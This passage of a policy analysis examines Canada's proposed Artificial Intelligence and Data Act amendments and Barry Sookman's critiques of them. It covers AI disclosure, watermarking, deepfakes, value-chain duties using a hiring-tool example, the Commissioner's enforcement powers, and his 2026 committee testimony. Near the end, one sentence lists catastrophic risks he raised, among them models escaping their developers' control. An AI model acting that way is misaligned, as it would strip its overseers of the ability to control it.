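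The EU legislature did not define its tiers entirely by itself either. The 10^23 line comes from European Commission guidelines that do not bind companies, as the Commission acknowledges in them. A European start-up with a small model therefore relies on a document with much the same weakness as Annex B, although the Commission has at least said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The important difference is that the EU legislature itself decided that ordinary models should have fewer duties than the most capable ones, while AIDA left even that decision to cabinet.

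### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Section 6 applied to all AI systems, including those neither general-purpose nor high-impact. If someone could foreseeably mistake a system for a human being, its operator had to ensure that the system clearly corrected the mistake without delay. Consumer products that people could communicate with only through a physical device, such as a talking toy, could instead carry a prominent notice on the device or its packaging.

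Sookman thought the aim of the disclosure duty might be laudable and that disclosure could become crucial for trust. But he feared "warning fatigue", in which people see so many notices that they stop reading them. He also wondered whether the duty reflected a "historical bias against AI" that would fade as people got used to talking to machines. He suggested a power to add further exceptions if these problems appeared.

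The wording of section 6 already dealt with most of this, though Sookman's extra exceptions would have done no harm. An ordinary search box needed no notice, because nobody would take it for a person. Where notice was required, it did not have to be repeated constantly. The duty would apply less often if people came to assume that every customer-service agent was a machine, but ISED expected AI to become harder to tell from a human.

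His doubts about labelling were more technical. Watermarking adds a hidden pattern to a text, image or recording so that software can later recognise it as AI-generated. Sookman cited Martin Ebers, a law professor, on watermarking's limited accuracy and robustness and its lack of common standards. ISED agreed that watermarking was "currently a work in progress", so the draft required only best efforts. A company whose watermark failed would still have complied with that part of the law if it had really tried. But the same paragraph of the draft required "all measures prescribed by regulation", whether or not they were feasible, so cabinet could have ordered measures that did not work.

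On disclosure and labelling, AIDA would have been broadly in line with the EU, which has since gone ahead with its own rules despite similar doubts. Chatbots there have had to identify themselves since 2 August 2026, and generated content has to carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to do this. Generators on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

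### Copyright and deepfakes

Sookman argued for less regulation in most of his December post, but he thought the draft did too little on two subjects. The first was copyright in training data. He pointed to the EU's plan to make model providers adopt a copyright policy that respects owners' opt-outs and publish a summary of the content they trained on. The EU's adopted Act includes both duties and applies them to every general-purpose model, so his contrast with the Canadian draft still fully holds.

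Cabinet might have used its power over training data to require a similar summary in Canada, but the draft did not require it to. Adding the EU's rules to AIDA would also have put more duties on the makers of small, low-risk systems, which is in some tension with Sookman's main objection.

The second gap concerned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. Sookman complained that the new transparency rules did not address the use of people's names, likenesses or voices in fake pornography, cyberbullying or false stories. Labelling a pornographic deepfake would do little for the victim, who is humiliated even if viewers know it is fake.

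He overlooked how other parts of section 7 could have helped. AIDA's definition of harm included psychological harm to an individual, so the maker of a general-purpose image generator would have had to assess and mitigate its foreseeable use for sexual deepfakes. But section 7 would not have applied to an app built only to swap faces in videos, because such an app has one purpose. Its maker would not even have had to label its output. Unless one of the app's intended uses was on the schedule, AIDA would not have protected the people most likely to need protection from it.

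The EU did not ban such tools in 2024 either. It later banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X, the social network, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared there. The ban does not cover the other misuses on Sookman's list. If an advertiser clones an actor's voice, for example, the AI Act requires a label but not the actor's consent.

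## The duties along the value chain and who would enforce them

The original bill placed most of its duties on the "person responsible" for an AI system. The definition, which Austin and colleagues reproduce, covered anyone who designed, developed or supplied a system, or managed its operation, in the course of international or interprovincial trade. Three companies could therefore have the same duties for one product. Developers complained that they might have to answer for what happened after a customer took over the system. The November text dropped this category and gave each party in the value chain its own list of duties.

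### One hiring tool, three companies

Suppose a small lab in Montreal trains a machine learning model that scores how well a résumé matches a job advertisement. A software company in Toronto builds the model into a screening tool and sells it across Canada. A national retail chain runs the tool on its own computers to rank applicants. The tool falls within the employment class, so it is high-impact.

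| Party | What it had to do | What it had to pass on or publish |
|---|---|---|
| The lab (section 9) | Set up measures on training data and against biased output; keep records | A model card, for anyone it supplied with the model |
| The software company (section 10) | Assess likely impacts; reduce and test for risks; build in human oversight; make sure the tool works reliably | An operating manual, for whoever runs the tool |
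| The retailer (section 11) | Keep reducing and testing for risks; have people oversee the tool; let users give feedback | A public description of the tool; reports of serious incidents |

A model card is a short document describing a model to potential users, typically including what data went into it and where it performs badly. The draft left the card's contents to regulations. In Annex B, ISED said the lab's duties covered both harm and biased output, but section 9 mentions only biased output. The lab would have had to find out whether its model marked down women's résumés, while the software company and the retailer would have been responsible for other kinds of harm.

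The software company would have had to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. For example, a retailer might use the scores to decide which existing staff to lay off. As with general-purpose systems, the company would have had to repeat these steps after any change that created new risks, such as adding a feature that predicted which recruits would soon quit.

The retailer had to describe publicly how it used the tool, what kind of output the tool produced and what the retailer was doing about the risks. An applicant could have learned from this description that software ranked the résumés, but section 11 did not require the retailer to tell each applicant this or to explain a rejection.

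The incident rules might never have applied to a discriminatory hiring tool like this one, even though the government had put employment on the list because of discrimination. Like the operator of a general-purpose system, the retailer had to stop the tool and report to the AI and Data Commissioner only if it confirmed serious harm or a failure of its safeguards against serious harm. Biased output alone did not trigger the duty. ISED's examples of serious harm were death and bodily harm, but AIDA's definition of harm included economic loss, so a lawyer could have argued that shutting someone out of work was serious too. The original bill had a lower threshold. According to the law firm BLG (2022), it required notice to the minister when a system caused, or was likely to cause, "material" harm.

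Section 12 also required the software company and the retailer, but not the lab, to have a written accountability framework. The framework had to describe who was responsible for what, how the company managed risks and data, and what training its staff received. The retailer's version also had to explain how employees should report serious harm. ISED compared the framework to the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires.

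The draft never defined what it meant to manage a system's operations. The retailer in the example clearly manages the tool's operations. But if the software company ran the tool on its own servers and sent the retailer only a ranked list, the software company might have had to meet both section 10 and section 11. Companies often buy software this way, so the question would have come up frequently.

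### Answering for earlier gaps

Section 10(1)(f) required the software company to ensure that the section 9 measures were in place for any machine learning model in its tool, whether or not section 9 applied to the model's maker. The company would still have needed the data measures, the bias measures and the model card if it had trained the model itself or taken it from a foreign university that had no dealings with Canada.

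The retailer's duty under section 11(1)(a) was weaker because it had to remedy the software company's omissions only if it had reasonable grounds to believe there were any. It would not have had to audit its supplier routinely, but if no manual ever arrived, it could hardly have claimed to suspect nothing. The section 10 list also includes the model, so the retailer could have been responsible for training data that a lab two steps up the supply chain had collected.

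ISED wanted every system to meet the same minimum standards, even when AIDA did not apply to the companies that had made its parts. This is sensible for the applicant, since a biased score does the same damage wherever the model came from. But it could have been very awkward for the software company, which could test a finished model for bias but couldn't change how someone else had gathered the data. Unless the regulations accepted tests as a substitute, the company would have needed the lab's cooperation or a different model.

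Some large suppliers welcomed the division of roles. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company, told the committee that the minister's clearer rules for developers and deployers were "a positive development", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #109 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Her company offers customers models made by several other firms, so it would probably have had to pass on model cards for some of them. But she found the term "high impact" too ambiguous, and asked whether it covered autocorrect used by a police officer to write a traffic ticket.

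When Sookman read the October letter, he welcomed the end of compulsory self-classification and thought the new responsibilities might be more "nuanced". The relief from self-classification was smaller than it sounded, because a company still had to work out whether its system was high-impact to know which duties it had, and section 14 let the Commissioner order it to hand over its assessment. The Commissioner then had to say in writing, with reasons, whether the assessment was right. This would have helped a company unsure of its position, but the draft gave companies no right to ask for a ruling.

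### Models, researchers and open source

After reading the November text, Sookman objected that the rules for machine learning models amounted to "regulation of a technology, rather than an application". These models have uses ranging from image recognition to self-driving cars, and their makers include universities, start-ups and individuals who share their work on sites such as GitHub. He worried about the cost of compliance, but also that researchers might share less for fear of liability and that open-source projects might be too decentralised to comply.

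The objection is broader than the text of section 9 supports. The section applied only when someone made a model available in the course of interprovincial or international trade, for incorporation into a high-impact system. It would have covered the Montreal lab's résumé model but not a model the same lab sold for spotting diseased crops. Sookman described this condition accurately but gave it little weight in his argument.

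Sookman could have made more of how broad the high-impact classes were, since their breadth would also have put duties on more of the companies that supplied models. A model sold for sorting customers' messages, like the one in the furniture shop's tool, would have qualified. A language model that its maker advertised for hiring, among many other tasks, might have qualified too.

The November text treated research better than the original bill, which had covered designing and developing AI systems, and processing data for those purposes, if done in the course of trade. Under section 5.1, the duties began only when a system or model reached the market or came into use. ISED explained that nobody would have to demonstrate compliance during research and development. A lab that hoped to sell its model would still have needed to keep records from the start, because it might not be able to reconstruct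 them later. Section 9 was unlikely to affect an academic who published only a paper.

Sookman's worry about open source is much better founded, because the draft contained no exemption for it and did not specify whether giving a model away counted as making it available in the course of trade. AIDA's definition of a "person" included unincorporated associations, so a loose group of volunteers might have had to keep records that none of them was in charge of. Cabinet might not have been able to help them much, because section 37.1 let regulations treat different categories of AI systems differently but did not mention models.

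Exempting open-source developers from section 9 would have solved only part of the problem, because section 10(1)(f) would still have required the software company to ensure that somebody had taken the same measures. The company might then have preferred a commercial model whose maker could supply the paperwork. An effective exemption would have needed to change both sections, and Parliament would have had to accept less information about the models inside some hiring tools.

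Sookman also contrasted section 9 with the EU AI Act, which he said did not directly target models, but he contradicted this in the same post by describing the EU's tiers for general-purpose models. In his June 2024 paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, he narrowed the claim, writing that AIDA would regulate models "in circumstances in which they would not be regulated in the EU". The narrower claim is easier to defend because the EU's tiers for general-purpose models would not cover a model that only scores résumés.

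Some small AI companies wanted lighter rules for model makers, but Ewan Reid, who runs an Ottawa company that builds AI for spacecraft, said AI companies, particularly foreign ones, should have to give a regulator their training data and training logs. He told this to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in June 2026. His proposal would require much more disclosure than a model card, though his main concern was protecting Canadian data from foreign firms.

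### A commissioner inside the department

The original bill gave almost all enforcement powers to the minister, who could name a senior official of the department as AI and Data Commissioner and delegate powers to that official. The law firm Blakes contrasted this arrangement with that of the Privacy Commissioner, an independent agent of Parliament. In November 2023 Sookman told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AIDA would create "a bloated and unaccountable bureaucracy" at ISED, which would both write the rules and enforce them.

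Other critics feared that ISED's job of promoting industry would conflict with enforcing the law against AI companies. Sookman worried instead about too much regulation by people who knew too little about the sectors involved. A more independent commissioner could have resolved the other critics' concern without addressing his.

The November text gave the Commissioner several powers directly:

- to order a company to hand over its accountability framework, and to recommend corrections
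- to audit a company on reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the rules or was likely to
- during an audit, to enter business premises, copy data and test AI systems
- to order a company to audit itself or hire an independent auditor, at its own expense
- to exchange information with other regulators, including those for privacy, human rights, competition and banking

If the minister requested an audit, the Commissioner had to carry it out when there were reasonable grounds, even though audits were otherwise optional. If there were no reasonable grounds, the Commissioner had to refuse and give written reasons. The draft gave the minister no power to block an audit that the Commissioner wanted.

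Rachel Curran of Meta thought the audit and access powers went too far. According to openparliament.ca, she told the committee that they conflicted with the approach of the United States, Britain and other countries that had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November.

The minister kept the strongest powers. Only the minister could order a company to fix a breach, withdraw a system it could not bring into compliance, or shut down a high-impact or general-purpose system that posed a risk of imminent and serious harm. If the Commissioner audited the retailer and found that its tool unfairly rejected women, the Commissioner could recommend changes to the retailer's accountability framework, but only the minister could order the retailer to fix the tool.

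Sookman wrote in December that the amendments did "nothing to realistically make" the Commissioner independent of ISED. This is too strong, because a minister can take back delegated powers but not powers that an act gives to someone else. Still, the Commissioner would have remained an ISED official, and could have used the department's employees to carry out audits. The motions gave the Commissioner no fixed term or protection against dismissal. If nobody held the post, the minister was to exercise the Commissioner's powers, so a minister who disliked the arrangement could have left the post vacant. Sookman had asked for the Commissioner to answer to Parliament. The motions did not provide for this, though they required the Commissioner to publish an annual report online.

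He also wanted a right to appeal enforcement orders on questions of law or mixed law and fact, but the draft did not add one. A company could presumably still have sought judicial review in the Federal Court, but that is usually narrower than an appeal.

### Hub and spoke

Sookman's larger objection was to having one body regulate AI in every sector, and making the Commissioner independent would not have met it. He preferred a "hub and spoke" model, in which existing regulators (the spokes) deal with AI in their own fields and a central body (the hub) sets common standards, coordinates their work and looks for gaps. He pointed to Britain and to President Biden's executive order, under which a White House council coordinated the work of many departments.

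Sookman compared AI with microchips, which are in products that can kill people or be used to discriminate against them. He argued that governments did not create a ministry of microchips. The nuclear regulator deals with chips in power plants, transport authorities with chips in cars, and privacy regulators with computers that hold personal data. For AI, he proposed giving powers to several ministers: Justice for courts, policing, human rights and content moderation; Health for health care and emergency services; and Labour for employment. AIDA already let cabinet name a minister other than the industry minister, but only one for the whole act.

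Sookman wanted the Canadian Human Rights Commission to have all or most of the authority over bias. He told the committee that algorithms discriminate partly because they learn from data produced by people who discriminate. If ISED handled biased software while the commission handled biased managers, two bodies would be dealing with the same problem. This is a good argument for the résumé tool, which may simply have learned patterns from the retailer's past hiring.

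However, the commission would have been an awkward choice for this tool. The Canadian Human Rights Act covers federally regulated employers such as banks and airlines, while most retailers come under provincial human rights law. Sookman allowed for this in his December post by mentioning "similar agencies across the country", but several of them might then have had to examine the same tool separately. Human rights bodies also rely heavily on complaints, and an applicant whom software has ranked 400th seldom knows there is anything to complain about. AIDA's duties applied before the tool reached an employer. Sookman accepted that the existing agencies might lack the expertise to check software at the design stage, and said the government should pay to develop it.

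Sookman doubted that ISED had the knowledge to regulate so many uses of AI and expected it to need "massive hirings". But under his plan, a dozen existing regulators would also have needed AI specialists, and would have competed for the same people. He thought these regulators could teach bankers and doctors about AI more easily than ISED could teach AI experts about banking and medicine. He may be right, but he offered no figures for either.

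The November text came somewhat closer to Sookman's model. ISED intended the Commissioner to be a "central hub on AI regulation", and section 33.1 let the Commissioner make arrangements to assist nine other regulators and ministers with AI systems. Sookman wrote that AIDA had no way to give existing agencies the tools and knowledge they needed. He overlooked section 33.1, which could have given them the knowledge, though it gave them no new legal powers.

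Sookman's medical device example also fails, because the health minister already had powers to make rules under the Food and Drugs Act, and the schedule left medical devices out. He had warned that if Health Canada regulated these devices poorly, the job would pass to ISED, since AIDA would not let the health minister make further rules. Banks are a better example, because the services class would have covered decisions about loans, which the federal banking regulator knows far more about than ISED does.

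Sookman also expected AIDA to intrude on provincial powers, because it relied on Parliament's authority over trade and commerce to regulate largely provincial matters such as employment and health care. He thought the act would be harder to defend in court because it set no minimum level of harm, and he complained that the government had not explained how it would coordinate with the provinces.

### The June 2026 testimony

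Sookman returned to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 1 June 2026, more than a year after the bill had died, for a study of AI in Canada's strategic industries. This time he made a new argument, that laws like AIDA could do damage before they passed. AI products usually depend on contracts between many companies in several countries. He said that existing or prospective AI laws slowed the negotiation of these contracts, and that negotiation sometimes "just grind[s] to a halt". The parties could not agree on who would bear which risks, which standards applied or which duties each company had to pass on to its own suppliers.

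Under the November text, for example, the Toronto software company would want the Montreal lab to promise that its data measures met section 9, and the retailer would want the software company to promise the same about the whole tool. Each company would be promising to meet regulations that did not exist, with a possible fine of 3% of global revenues if it got them wrong. A foreign model maker with larger customers elsewhere might well have refused. Dividing the duties by role should have made contracts easier, because it settled who had to do what, but only once the regulations had explained what the duties involved.

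Sookman's evidence for the delays was his own practice, in which he has negotiated hundreds of technology agreements. "I can tell you this from experience," he told the members. He did not say how many contracts were delayed or for how long, and he named no examples, possibly because of client confidentiality. He also listed privacy law and the banking regulator's guidelines as part of the background to these negotiations, so it is hard to know how much of the delay was due to AIDA. In his written statement, he argued that AI adoption had accelerated while Canada had no federal AI law. AIDA was before Parliament for much of that time, so whatever its effect on individual contracts, it does not seem to have stopped companies from adopting AI.

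Sookman's advice on regulators had barely changed. He recommended that Health Canada handle AI in health care and the banking regulator handle AI in banks, with one department coordinating them. When Ted Falk, a Conservative member, asked what had been worst about Bill C-27, Sookman named the lack of consultation, the concentration of power in one ministry and the attempt to regulate the technology instead of its uses.

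He made an exception for "increasingly autonomous frontier systems" that could create catastrophic risks and for AI that controls critical infrastructure, where he said caution was warranted. The risks that concerned him included expert help with making biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. He pointed to U.S. state laws without endorsing any of them. California's, for example, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents.

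This exception fits poorly with his rule about regulating uses. California's law applies to developers because of the kind of model they build, before any customer has chosen a use for it. Sookman had allowed for such an exception in 2023, when he wrote that frontier models that could help create biological hazards might need their own law. AIDA's section on models would not have served that purpose, because the only risk it required a model's maker to reduce was biased output.
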